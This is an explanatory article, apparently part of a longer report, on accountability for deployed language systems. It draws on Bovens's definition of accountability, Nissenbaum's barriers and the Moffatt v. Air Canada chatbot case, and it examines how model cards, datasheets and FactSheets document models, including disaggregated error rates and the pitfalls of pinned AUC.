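# Accountability for deployed language systems and the role of model cards

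## What does accountability require of a deployed language system?

A language system is a product that generates text for its users, such as a chatbot on an airline's website, an assistant that drafts clinical notes, or an agent that sends email on someone's behalf. Accountability for such a system concerns who must answer for what it writes and does, to whom, and with what consequences. Companies have sold software that writes prose since 1990 (van Miltenburg and Lin, 2025, *Natural Language Generation*). The early products mostly turned tables of figures into weather, financial and sports reports, using rules and templates that a programmer could inspect and change. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the public has become familiar with a different kind of product, built on large language models, which are networks trained on vast amounts of text and then adjusted to follow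 instructions. These models write fluently, but no rule guarantees that what they write is true.

People who lose money or suffer harm after relying on a sentence from a language system want someone to explain it and put it right. The model card, an early response from the field, is a document that states a model's intended uses, measured performance and limits. Whether any document can make a company accountable depends on what accountability requires.

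### The model and the system built on it

A deployed language system includes a trained model, the instructions that steer it, filters that block some requests or replies, the databases it searches, the tools it can operate and the screen on which a user types. One model may serve an airline's help desk and a law firm's research tool, with different instructions and sources in each. If the airline's chatbot misstates a refund rule, the model may have invented the rule, or somebody may have loaded last year's rules. Testing the model alone would not reveal that the rules were out of date.

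The developer trains the model and releases it or sells access to it. The deployer offers a language system to users, often built on another company's model. The user types the request. The affected person is anyone who experiences the consequences, and may not be the user. For example, a language system may rank a job applicant's letter without the applicant ever learning that the system exists.

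Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, a review of 122 studies on accountability in applications of language models, call it a common misconception to treat the model as the thing to govern. No single party, they argue, has a complete view of how the system behaves. They therefore list, for each party, the records through which others can hold it to account. In condensed form:

| Party | What it decides | Records it can produce |
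|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training data, the trained network, its release | Model card, evaluation reports |
| Builder of the application (often the deployer itself) | Instructions, data sources, tools, filters | Design reasons, application logs, the sources behind a reply |
| Deployer | Where the system works, who reviews it, who may overrule it | Policies, assignment of roles, audit trails |
| Professional who uses the output | How to phrase the request, whether to trust the reply | Review records, sign-off |

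Affected people and regulators stand on the other side of this scheme. They are the ones to whom the rest must answer.

### An actor, a forum and possible consequences

Most of this literature takes its definition from Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), an article about the institutions of the European Union. Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor must explain and defend what it did. The forum may question and judge that account, and the judgement can have consequences for the actor. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, describes this more plainly as the forum being able to request information, discuss it with the actor, and sanction the actor.

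Bovens's definition requires an actor to be obliged to explain its conduct to a particular forum, so it excludes a press release addressed to everybody and an account that the actor gives only when it chooses. The obligation can be informal or even self-imposed, as with a voluntary audit. A developer's own promise to publish test results could therefore qualify, provided that someone can question the results and a bad answer can have consequences.

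Scholars have disputed whether that last condition belongs in the definition, since reporting and debate might seem to be enough. Bovens includes it because the possibility of sanctions, even if no one imposes them, separates being held to account from merely supplying information. He writes "consequences" rather than "sanctions" because some forums, such as ombudsmen, often have no power to punish but still secure redress. A different body may also impose the consequences, as when an audit office exposes waste and a parliament acts on the finding. An academic who tests a chatbot can play a part like the audit office's if a court or regulator can act on the result.

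Bovens wrote with public bodies in mind, and a company that deploys a chatbot faces a less orderly set of forums, including courts, regulators, professional bodies, journalists and customers. Each applies different criteria. Bovens considers legal accountability the least ambiguous kind because courts apply detailed standards, while customers often lack any means to judge or sanction the company. It matters a good deal which forum people mean. *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* (Lechterman, 2021) repeats the observation that the World Bank is highly accountable to the governments that authorise it and hardly at all to the people its decisions affect. A developer can likewise answer promptly to the businesses that buy access to its model and not at all to those businesses' customers.

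Sources differ on whether to treat the system itself as the actor. Kun complains that people too often cannot question today's AI, let alone sanction it, which treats the software as the party that should answer. Lechterman reports a philosophical argument that software can be accountable without being to blame, because people can modify or delete it. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, object to the popular phrase "accountable algorithms" because it draws attention away from those who develop, own and operate the technology. Their objection seems right for practical purposes. Deleting a chatbot does not get a customer a refund, and the decision to delete or repair it belongs to a company, which a forum can question. *No One to Blame* (2026), a paper on AI agents, likewise follows earlier work in naming people, including developers and users,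 as the actors and regulatory bodies as an example of the forum.

Accountability also needs a separately established standard to judge against. Lechterman argues, against writers who expect accountability to solve bias and opacity along the way, that its main job is to verify compliance with principles already settled. Where the law sets no standard, a company's own published statement of what its product is for may be the only one available, in which case the company writes the rule by which others will judge it.

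### Transparency, responsibility, liability and auditability

Transparency is the closest of the terms that people often use as if they meant accountability. Bovens calls openness an important prerequisite for accountability but not enough, since it does not necessarily involve scrutiny by any specific forum. For example, a company can publish two hundred pages about a model that nobody with power over the company reads.

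Nakao (2025), in *Accountability of Generative AI*, applies the point to systems that generate text and images. Accountability has to hold among everyone involved in design, development and operation, so openness about the technology at one stage is not enough. Openness still helps, because people can take responsibility for results more easily when they can explain them. But even experts cannot fully trace why a current system produced a particular output, and Nakao concludes that essentially nobody can account for outputs in that sense. If this proves permanent, Nakao argues, society could forbid the technology where no one can answer for its results, or keep using it as people use natural forces they only partly understand. The second option would require a precautionary rule, like the one that keeps a medicine off the market until trials show it is safe. Nakao wants citizens to help decide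 how much risk to accept, and notes that there is no agreement on that yet.

Nakao argues persuasively that transparency is not enough. His conclusion that nobody can account for outputs is narrower than it sounds, because for Bovens an actor has to explain its *conduct*. A company that cannot explain why a network produced a certain word can still explain why it used the network to handle refunds, what it tested beforehand, and why it left a known error in place. Being unable to explain outputs matters most when a person is owed reasons for the output itself, as when a system recommends refusing someone a loan.

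Responsibility concerns who caused a state of affairs and deserves praise or blame for it. As Lechterman reads her, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum holds that a party can be accountable without being responsible, since one may have to answer for a subordinate, a pet or a technological artefact. Some other philosophers hold that a party can be accountable only for what it is responsible for. Nissenbaum's view suits language systems better, because a deployer may have taken no part in the training that produced a bad reply.

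Liability is a duty to compensate. Cooper and colleagues distinguish liable parties, who step forward to pay, from accountable parties, who step forward to answer. Under strict liability, a company pays even if no one proves fault, so it may not have to explain anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that focusing only on who must pay overlooks much that matters, including answerability.

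Auditability is a property of the system and the organisation around it. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) defines it as the characteristics, processes and design features that enable or facilitate an audit, so that interested third parties can probe, understand and review how the system behaves. Documentation and access to logs are a large part of it. A system can be auditable without ever being audited, or without anyone acting on an audit's findings.

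### Four barriers to accountability

Nissenbaum warned in 1996 that society's growing dependence on computers was eroding accountability, and named four barriers to it. In a 2022 paper, Cooper, Nissenbaum and two colleagues applied those barriers to machine learning, meaning software that derives its behaviour from data.

The problem of many hands is the difficulty of assigning blame when many people contributed to a result. Ordinary software already had this problem, with scattered teams, borrowed components and hardware that might be at fault. Machine learning adds a long pipeline in which different people frame the task, choose the data, train and select the model, and monitor it in use. It also adds pre-trained models, which large companies release for general purposes and smaller companies adapt to specific ones. If harm arises from a mismatch between the general design and the specific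 use, blame is hard to divide, though Cooper and colleagues suggest that the model's creator may bear some of it if the creator left the intended use vague. They regard tracing such harms as a solvable technical challenge.

"Bugs" are errors that people excuse as inevitable. In 1996 this excuse often looked like an evasion, but it is more plausible for a statistical system, which everyone expects to be wrong some of the time. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer detector that is 94 per cent accurate in testing and in use. Its makers can describe every missed tumour as part of the expected 6 per cent, so that no one answers for any of them.

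Blaming the computer shifts fault onto something that cannot be held responsible, which Nissenbaum compared to blaming the bullet in a shooting. Machine learning gives companies new ways to do this. They can say that an error fell within the system's mathematically proven margin, or that training involves randomness, so nobody chose the result. Cooper and colleagues note that developers can use such excuses together. If they can't dismiss an individual error as a bug, they can reply that the system met its specification, and if that fails, they can call the error a bug again. But people chose the margin and, in a medical system, decided that it was good enough for patients.

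Ownership without liability is the industry's habit of claiming strong property rights while disclaiming responsibility for harm. Vendors refuse independent auditors, citing trade secrecy, and deny liability in their terms of service. Some also blame users for misuse when the product's instructions were unclear or misleading.

All four barriers to accountability can be reduced. Cooper and colleagues recommend standards of care for reusing pre-trained models, audits at each stage of the pipeline instead of one at the end, and strict liability for some harms, so that those best placed to prevent a harm pay for it even when they are not at fault.

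### What generated text makes worse

Language systems raise the barrier of bugs more than any other barrier to accountability. A tumour detector has a right answer for each image, so its error rate has a clear meaning. A request for text usually has many acceptable replies, and van Miltenburg and Lin observe that judging generated text is now often as hard as generating it. Without agreement on what makes a reply correct, developers have no single error rate to publish and no obvious way to separate defects from matters of taste. False statements are an exception because they are clearly errors, but some may be unavoidable. Chaturvedi and colleagues cite a proof that a model whose probabilities faithfully match its training text must state falsehoods at a certain minimum rate, which depends on how many facts occur only once in that text. They conclude that errors no update will eliminate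 need governing now. A company might cite the proof as an excuse, but the proof has no bearing on which questions the company lets its system answer.

People also blame a computer more easily when it converses. The affected person first deals with a system that replies, apologises and appears to take charge, while the people behind it are less visible. *Follow the Norm* (2026) lists this among the current barriers, noting that systems that look more human encourage users to treat them as accountable persons, which they are not.

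Accountability also requires evidence, but a language system can answer the same request differently each time, so a user who tries to reproduce a harmful answer may get a harmless one. Facchini (2026) allowed for this in *Auditing a Moving Target*, which tested whether language models favour some startup founders over others. Each model judged the same business pitch 25 times for each of 216 founder profiles, making 5,400 decisions. Every model gave more money to founders from elite universities, a pattern no founder could have discovered from a single refusal.

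The models also changed. Of four that Facchini tested in September 2025, two had been retired a year later and a third was no longer available on the hosting service he had used. The fourth still ran under its old name, but the advantage it gave to elite graduates had shrunk by about a fifth. Facchini cannot say what had changed in the model. His software in 2025 did not store which model the server reported using, and only the original program code shows which one he had requested. In their documents, the companies promised between zero and six months' notice of changes. Nakao writes that when results shift, outsiders cannot tell whether their own wording caused it or the company altered the system. So the many hands now include those of a developer who can change a deployer's product without the deployer doing anything.

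Ownership without liability seems to depend least on text, because trade secrets and disclaimers protect the owner of an image classifier just as well.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, illustrates the whole accountability relation. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and the same day Moffatt looked on Air Canada's website for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto at the airline's reduced bereavement rate. The website's chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the reply linked to a page on which the airline ruled out bereavement fares after travel. Moffatt relied on the chatbot's answer, bought two one-way tickets for $1,630.36 in total, and applied for the reduction on 17 November.

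Months of email followed. In February 2023, after Moffatt sent a screenshot of the reply, an airline representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. The airline did not pay the refund. At this stage Moffatt could ask for an explanation, and got one, but could not impose any consequences, so the process fell short of accountability by Bovens's test.

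In the Air Canada case, the tribunal was the forum and the company was the actor. Bovens describes holding the organisation accountable as a common way around the problem of many hands, because a court then does not have to find the individual at fault. The tribunal did not need to establish who had written the chatbot's instructions or whether an outside vendor had built it. The obligation came from the law of negligent misrepresentation, which requires a business to take reasonable care that what it tells customers is accurate. The conduct at issue was the airline's care over its chatbot, not how the chatbot produced its answer.

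The airline argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to imply that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions" and called it a remarkable submission. He rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it. The airline's argument is a nearly pure example of blaming the computer, which Nissenbaum identifies as a barrier to accountability.

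The questioning took place in writing. Air Canada said that the correct rule was available elsewhere on the site, but did not explain why customers should trust one page over another or check each against the rest. It relied on terms in its tariff, the contract that governs its fares, but did not supply the relevant part. It produced no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, so Rivers accepted the fare of about $380 each way that Moffatt recalled from a telephone call. He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care and ordered it to pay $812.02, of which $650.88 was damages and the rest was interest and fees.

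The scope of the decision is less certain. In his commentary *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the lawyer Barry Sookman considers it an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed automated tools. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about the nature of its chatbot, so the decision does not show whether it used a language model, and the tribunal's reasoning did not depend on whether it did.

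A model card from the developer of the underlying software would have contained nothing about bereavement fares, but a document about the chatbot itself could have been more useful. If the airline had recorded which questions the chatbot was meant to handle, how often anyone checked its replies against the fare rules, and what those checks found, the tribunal would have had direct evidence on reasonable care, which might have favoured either side. If the airline had also kept a log of the conversation, marked with the chatbot version in use that day, the case would not have depended on Moffatt taking a screenshot. A published warning to verify fares elsewhere might have given the airline an argument that Moffatt's reliance was unreasonable, though Rivers was unsympathetic to the idea that customers should double-check. None of these documents would have created the duty of care or the tribunal,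 or made the airline pay.

Moffatt was in one respect an easy case, because the airline's own page proved that the reply was false and the loss was easy to calculate. Each founder in Facchini's experiment would have only a single, plausibly worded refusal. Any unfairness would appear only across thousands of decisions, made by a version of the system that may no longer exist. Such claims fail unless someone gathered and kept the evidence in advance, so documentation matters much more for them than it did in Moffatt.

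### Six requirements

Together, the definition, the barriers and the case suggest six requirements for an accountable deployed language system. Companies can put the first four in documents and records, but the last two depend on institutions.

1. A named party that answers for the system as users meet it. Where a developer and a deployer share the work, each needs to have accepted its part before anything goes wrong, or many hands will defeat the person who complains.
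2. Stated purposes and limits, specific enough that a forum could find a use to be outside them. "General assistance" would fail this.
3. Evidence of behaviour: results of tests on the kinds of request and the groups of people that the system will actually meet, including the tests it did badly on.
4. Records tied to versions, so that a person can connect a particular reply, or a particular test result, to the model, instructions and data in service on that date.
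5. A forum able to check. It needs access to the evidence, the competence to interpret it, and the standing to demand more when the first answer is as thin as Air Canada's was.
6. A remedy, which may be money, a correction, a fresh decision by a human being or the withdrawal of the system, and which the affected person can obtain at a cost in proportion to the loss. Moffatt paid $125 in tribunal fees, got them back, and waited fifteen months from the first flight to the order.

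## What does a model card contain, and what was it meant to achieve?

Model cards mainly serve two of those requirements, by stating a model's purposes and limits and by giving evidence of its behaviour. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers release a one- or two-page record with each trained model. Most of the nine authors worked at Google, and they presented the paper at a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in January 2019. They concentrated on models for narrow tasks that affect people, such as detecting a smile in a photograph or scoring a comment for abuse, but thought the format could describe any trained model.

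### Errors that users found first

In 2018 machine learning had no standard stress tests and no standard format for reporting results. A company that adopted someone else's model learned little from the documentation, if there was any, about how well the model worked or for whom. Mitchell and colleagues complain that systematic errors in commercial models came to light only after release, when the people they harmed reported them. Their main example is the experience of Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, who found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She then helped to test products that guess gender from photographs. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) report in their summary of the results, in *Datasheets for Datasets*, that three commercial classifiers were nearly perfect on lighter-skinned men but had error rates as high as 33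 per cent on darker-skinned women.

An overall accuracy figure can hide a model's poor performance for particular groups. Mitchell and colleagues point to other industries that were slow to test for such differences. Car makers began using crash-test dummies with typical female characteristics only after researchers found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts. Drugs that companies had tested only on men led to overdoses in women, and in 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration began to require trial results broken down by age, race and gender. The equivalent for models is disaggregated evaluation, which reports test results separately for each relevant group or condition, and for their combinations.

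Mitchell and colleagues use a 1976 lawsuit to explain why combinations of groups matter. Emma DeGraffenreid and others accused General Motors of refusing to hire Black women. The judges noted that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people in its factories, and concluded that it could not be discriminating against Black women. But the secretaries were white and the Black factory workers were men. Separate hiring figures for women and for Black people would both have looked acceptable.

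The paper lists seven kinds of reader for a model card. Five build, buy or adapt models: engineers checking whether a model suits a task, rival developers comparing results, software teams designing a product around its predictions, organisations deciding whether to adopt it, and people with some technical knowledge who want to adjust it. The other two are policymakers and people affected by a model. Those affected might "use information in the card to pursue remedies".

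That phrase is the proposal's most direct link to accountability, but the paper does not develop it. A rejected job applicant would first have to learn that a model had scored the application, then identify the model and find its card. If the developer had written there that the model was unsuitable for hiring, the applicant could then show a court or regulator that the employer had ignored a published warning. But the card gives the applicant no right to know that a model was used, or which one.

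Mitchell and colleagues also offer developers a commercial reason to publish model cards. Customers could compare documented models and choose the one that best suits their purpose. This works best once most developers publish cards, as Mitchell and colleagues partly acknowledge by making the comparison conditional on cards becoming standard. Before then, a developer that reports its error rates by group mostly gives critics information that its competitors withhold.

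### The nine sections

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" divides a card into nine sections and suggests what belongs in each. The list is meant as a starting point that developers can adapt.

| Section | What the developer should provide |
|---|---|
| Model details | Who built the model and when, its version and type, how they trained it, its licence, and an address for questions |
| Intended use | The uses and users the developer had in mind, and uses that are out of scope |
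| Factors | Groups of people, equipment and surroundings that could change performance, and which of these the developer tested |
| Metrics | The measures of performance and the reasons for choosing them, any cut-off score, and the uncertainty in the figures |
| Evaluation data | The test datasets, why the developer chose them, and how it prepared them |
| Training data | The same information about the data the model learned from or, if that is impossible, at least the distribution of groups in it |
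| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor separately and for factors in combination |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, uses that bear on health or safety, likely harms and who would suffer them, and steps to reduce risk |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining concerns, such as groups missing from the test data or further tests that someone should run |

Some of these entries help accountability in ways their titles don't suggest. The version number lets people connect a known fault to the right release. "Model Cards for Model Reporting" models the out-of-scope uses on warning labels for food and toys, and they can be very specific. One of its examples is "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens", where a token is a word or part of a word. Under "Factors", the developer is asked to list the conditions that probably matter and the ones it tested, and to explain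 any difference, which means recording the relevant conditions it did not test.

The evaluation data should include datasets that outsiders can obtain, so they can run the tests themselves. It should also contain difficult cases. For example, for a hypothetical model used in a workplace with similar staff, Mitchell and colleagues recommend one test on people who resemble the staff and another on people who don't, such as children and the elderly, because the second test may expose faults that routine use would not.

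Sorting people into groups for such tests is delicate because someone has to decide each person's race or gender, and storing the answer creates a privacy risk. The authors prefer labels that people chose for themselves. If those are not available, the dataset should include a clear statement that the labels record how somebody else perceived the person.

The format also gives developers a good deal of freedom. They may define the intended use as broadly as they like, but a purpose such as "labelling images" gives a forum very little to judge against. They may also keep proprietary training techniques private and withhold most details of the training data as confidential. The nine headings alone therefore guarantee very little, and how much developers write under each one is an empirical question.

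### Four error rates

For a model that sorts things into two classes, a confusion matrix is a table that counts test results by whether the model predicted yes or no and whether it was right. Mitchell and colleagues take four error rates from this table and recommend that developers publish all four.

Suppose a filter reads 1,200 comments, of which 1,000 are harmless and 200 are toxic. Of the harmless comments, 900 mention no identity group and 100 mention one, for instance because the writer mentions being gay or Muslim.

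| Invented figures | No identity group mentioned | Identity group mentioned | All comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, and the filter passes it | 864 | 70 | 934 |
| Harmless, but the filter flags it | 36 | 30 | 66 |
| Toxic, and the filter flags it | 135 | 45 | 180 |
| Toxic, but the filter passes it | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| False positive rate | 4% | 30% | 6.6% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 10% | 10% |
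| False discovery rate | 21% | 40% | 27% |
| False omission rate | 1.7% | 6.7% | 2.1% |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless comments that the filter flags (66 out of 1,000). The false negative rate is the share of toxic comments that it misses (20 out of 200). The false discovery rate is the share of flagged comments that are harmless (66 out of 246), so more than a quarter of a moderator's queue would be false alarms. The false omission rate is the share of passed comments that are toxic (20 out of 954).

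The overall false positive rate of 6.6 per cent is correct but badly misleading. It is close to the 4 per cent rate for comments that mention no identity group because those make up nine in ten harmless comments. The filter flags 30 per cent of harmless comments about being gay, which no reader could work out from the average.

People also disagree about which errors matter most. In the paper's example, those who run a surveillance system may want a low false negative rate, to avoid missing anyone, while those under surveillance may want a low false positive rate. Mitchell and colleagues want the developer to say which errors it tried hardest to avoid, and why, but they do not try to settle such conflicts themselves.

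Equal error rates across groups correspond to some formal definitions of fairness. If the false negative rates are equal, the model satisfies equality of opportunity. If the false positive rates are equal too, it satisfies equality of odds. The invented filter meets equality of opportunity, since it misses 10 per cent of toxic comments in both columns, but it fails equality of odds because its false positive rates differ widely. A developer could truthfully advertise that the filter had passed a recognised fairness test. Equality of opportunity makes most sense where a "yes" is something people want, such as a loan, and a false negative denies them a chance they deserve. Here a "yes" accuses someone of writing a toxic comment, so the unfairness lies in the false positives.

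*Reading Between the Demographic Lines* (2020) applies this comparison to a real toxicity classifier, using the false positive and false negative rates for comments that mention identities and for comments that don't. It also tests for false positives on tweets by members of the US House of Representatives that contain words such as "transgender" or "Jewish". Every flag counts as a mistake, on the assumption that politicians do not tweet toxic content. That assumption probably doesn't always hold, but it spares the researchers from labelling the tweets by hand.

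### The smile detector

Mitchell and colleagues filled in two cards to show how the format works. One describes a smile detector that researchers at Google and the University of Toronto built in 2018. They adjusted a face-recognition network to give a yes-or-no answer about smiling and tested it on CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs. The detector's intended uses include adding cartoon smiles to pictures, describing photographs to blind people and finding smiling photos automatically. Detecting emotion is out of scope, because the people who labelled the photographs judged only how a face looked.

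The results cover men and women, younger and older people, and each combination of gender and age. All four error rates lay between about 4 and 14 per cent. The false discovery rate was much higher for older men than for any other group, meaning that the model was more often wrong when it classified an older man as smiling. Men as a whole had a higher false negative rate, so the model missed more of their smiles. "Model Cards for Model Reporting" advises against using the detector on a diverse audience. It suggests that the detector suits an application that picks out "fun moments", where finding smiles matters more than noticing their absence, and that further training on pictures of older men might even out the errors.

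The results for older men also show why a single error rate is hard to interpret. The false discovery rate for a group rises if the model makes more mistakes about that group, but it also rises if the group smiles less often in the test photographs, because a smaller share of the reported smiles are then real. Readers also need the false positive rate to distinguish between these causes, and the card includes both rates.

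Errors on darker-skinned women helped to motivate the proposal, yet the smile detector's card has no results by race or skin type, because no public smile dataset recorded them. Mitchell and colleagues list both among the relevant factors and admit the gap under "Caveats". The format worked as they designed it, because readers can see what is missing, but they still can't learn from the card whether the detector works on darker faces.

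### The toxicity scorer

The other card describes the model behind Perspective API, a service from Jigsaw, a Google unit. The model processes text but doesn't generate it. It scores how likely people are to perceive a comment as toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone leave a discussion. Jigsaw intended it to help human moderators and give feedback to people writing comments. Fully automated moderation and judgements about particular individuals are out of scope. The training data was proprietary, and the card describes it only in outline, as comments from online forums such as Wikipedia and the *New York Times* that paid crowds or volunteers online had labelled as toxic or not.

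Real comments make a poor test of whether the model treats groups alike, because some groups receive far more abuse than others. The testers therefore wrote template sentences and swapped identity terms into them. Each sentence should be clearly toxic or clearly harmless whichever term it contains, so if the score changes with the term, the fault is in the model. *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) describes the original set as about 77,000 examples, half of them toxic, covering 50 identity terms. The card uses a version that also combines terms. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such sentences cover only a small range of very specific comments.

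The measure on the card is called pinned AUC. AUC, or "area under the curve", is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen toxic comment a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. It needs no cut-off score, which is convenient for a service whose customers choose their own. To "pin" the measure to a term such as "gay", the tester builds a test set, half from sentences containing the term and half from a random sample of all sentences, and calculates the model's AUC on it.

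An AUC calculated only on sentences containing "gay" can miss a bias in the model. If the model correctly ranks abusive sentences about gay people above harmless ones but scores all of them too high, that AUC will still look excellent. Mixing harmless sentences about gay people with toxic sentences about other subjects exposes the inflated scores, because a harmless sentence that scores above a toxic one counts as an error.

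Version 1 of the scorer had this fault. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019), a companion paper from the Jigsaw team, tests each comparison separately and finds that version 1 ranked sentences well within each group but failed at ranking harmless sentences containing "homosexual", "gay" or "lesbian" below toxic sentences in general. A website that blocked everything above a fixed score would have blocked many harmless remarks by and about gay people.

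Mitchell and colleagues compare versions 1 and 5 on the card. Version 1 performs poorly for "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual". Jigsaw then applied techniques to reduce the bias, and version 5 performs much more evenly. Borkan and colleagues give figures for versions 1 and 6: pinned AUC rose from 0.87 to 0.96 for "gay", from 0.85 to 0.98 for "homosexual" and from 0.91 to 0.99 for "lesbian". The companion paper notes that the bias in version 6 was smaller but had not gone away.

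Mitchell and colleagues take the comparison to show that developers need to update a card with every release, and that routine cards might have helped Jigsaw find the problem earlier. The need for updates is hard to dispute. The claim about earlier detection is plausible, but the example cannot establish it, because users of version 1 had already noticed the problem before anyone wrote this card. A card at launch would have helped only if someone had thought to test those particular words.

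In March 2019, two months after the conference, Borkan and colleagues, who included one of the model card authors, reported that the card's measure, pinned AUC, misleads unless every group has the same proportion of toxic and harmless examples. They deleted a random half of the harmless sentences containing "gay" from the test, and repeated this 100 times. Version 1's score for that term rose from 0.87 to 0.91, although the model had not changed. The score rose because pinned AUC is in effect an average over several kinds of pairs of toxic and harmless sentences, weighted by how many of each kind the test contains, and the deletions removed many of the pairs that version 1 got wrong.

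The balanced template set avoids this distortion, so the card's comparison of versions is still valid. But the Jigsaw team observed that in real data, few comments containing "gay" are harmless. A developer who calculated pinned AUC on real comments could, in good faith, publish a card that makes a biased model look better than it is.

### Data statements, datasheets and FactSheets

Several groups proposed similar documents in 2018 for different parts of the development process. In *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, Bender and Friedman (2018) wanted developers of language technology to describe whose language their data contains. They were concerned about the harm that follows when developers build technology with data from some populations and use it on others.

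Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets, borrowing the idea from electronics, where even the simplest component comes with a sheet giving its test results and recommended uses. Creators answer questions about each stage of a dataset's life, including why they created it, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled it, what it is suitable for, how they distribute it, and who maintains it. The datasheet is meant to inform people who will use the data and to make its creators think, so Gebru and colleagues advise creators to read the questions before collecting anything and oppose automating the answers. Gebru and Mitchell both worked on the model card paper, which treats datasheets as a complement to model cards, with the datasheet describing what went into the model and the card describing how the finished model performs.

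In *FactSheets*, first posted shortly before the model card paper appeared, IBM researchers Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues (2018) propose documenting the finished service. They argue that customers use a service that may combine many models, and that safe components can form an unsafe system. A speech translation service, for example, needs one model to recognise words and another to translate them. Documenting the whole service comes closer to describing a deployed language system as people use it.

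Arnold and colleagues at IBM modelled the FactSheet on the supplier's declaration of conformity, a document in which a manufacturer states that its product meets a standard. Suppliers usually run the tests themselves and often publish the declaration voluntarily. Because a supplier that chooses its own measures and test conditions may choose flattering ones, the team wanted the industry to set both in advance. If the definitions were precise enough, customers could reproduce the results and might not need independent testers.

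### What the authors thought a card could not do

Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a model card's usefulness and accuracy depend on its creator's integrity. They doubted that anyone could standardise cards tightly enough, at least in the near term, to prevent deliberate or accidental misleading claims about a model. They therefore described the card as one tool among many, to be used alongside third-party audits, attempts by technical and non-technical people to make the model fail, and better ways for users to report problems.

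The problems with pinned AUC support their caution. The measure had an exact mathematical definition, and its inventors wanted to find bias in their own company's model, yet it could still give a false impression on ordinary data. A fixed standard would have had the benefit of preventing developers from choosing a convenient measure, but a standard set in early 2019 might well have prescribed pinned AUC.

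"Model Cards for Model Reporting" also says that cards are meant to be used after someone has carefully reviewed a model and decided that the foreseeable benefits of releasing it outweigh the foreseeable risks. The card records the model's properties for its users, but the format doesn't specify how bad a result has to be before a developer should hold the model back.

### OpenAI's card for a child-safety classifier

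Developers still write cards of the original kind for models with a single, well-defined task. OpenAI (2026) published one on 16 November for a classifier that detects child sexual abuse images. The classifier, which is not a language system, takes an image and estimates how likely it is to show abuse, so testers can count its errors.

Online platforms have long compared uploads with digital fingerprints of abuse images that investigators have already identified. That method cannot recognise new images, so platforms rely on classifiers to detect them. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), no developer had published a model card for such a classifier before OpenAI did. ROOST, which makes free safety software, was a launch partner for OpenAI's tool and so had an interest in praising the release, but it had campaigned for such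 cards beforehand.

In *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, including Mitchell (2026), report from the card that the main detection signal correctly flagged about 61.3 per cent of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5 to 90.3 per cent for the other racial groups. The classifier therefore missed about 39 per cent of the abuse images in the first group and 10 to 16 per cent in the others. If the test images resemble those in circulation, abuse of Black children is more likely to go undetected.

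Disaggregated evaluation exists to produce results like this, and platforms can act on them. A platform might lower the score at which an image goes to a human reviewer, accepting more false alarms to miss fewer children. OpenAI also disclosed that the classifier performed worse on images of the youngest children and had not been tested on video.

ROOST also highlights the card's warning that the share of flags that are correct can be very different on real traffic than in a test, because the false discovery rate depends on how common abuse is. Suppose a hypothetical classifier detects 80 per cent of abuse images and wrongly flags 1 per cent of innocent ones. In a test set where half the images show abuse, almost 99 per cent of its flags are correct. On a platform where one image in 10,000 shows abuse, a million uploads would contain 100 such images. The same classifier would find 80 of them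 and also flag about 10,000 innocent pictures, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. A platform that planned its reviewing staff from the test figure alone would have far too few reviewers.

Rodriguez and colleagues credit OpenAI with making the disparity visible and say it should now be expected to investigate the causes and demonstrate improvement. They name fear of criticism, and even of liability, as a major obstacle to such openness. OpenAI's competitors publish no cards for their classifiers, so outsiders can't tell whether those products protect Black children better or worse than OpenAI's, and only OpenAI is open to criticism over its figures. Rodriguez and colleagues also question the categories themselves, since image classifiers respond to physical appearance, which US racial labels do not measure.

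In the 2018 design, Mitchell and colleagues wanted test data that third parties could obtain. That cannot work here because possessing these images is a crime in most countries. OpenAI tested its classifier on restricted material from past cases through a partnership with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US organisation, so an outside researcher cannot simply download the test set and repeat the measurement. ROOST reports that OpenAI's card includes a call for shared, independent benchmarks. These would need an organisation with lawful access to the images to run every company's classifier on the same set.

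## Can a model card describe a system that generates text?

OpenAI's image classifier performs one task on each picture, so its card can report how often it is wrong. Most language systems are used for many tasks. One user wants a condolence letter and the next wants a tax calculation, and the card, written before release, has to be useful to both. Much of the 2018 format still works for such a system, but the error rates central to it usually don't. Developers have responded with much longer documents, now often called system cards, which contain other kinds of evidence.

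### Scoring text without an answer key

Open-ended requests have no correct answers from which to build a confusion matrix, so testers write a rubric listing what a good reply should include or avoid. A person or another model then marks each reply against the rubric. HealthBench, a public test of health advice, works this way.

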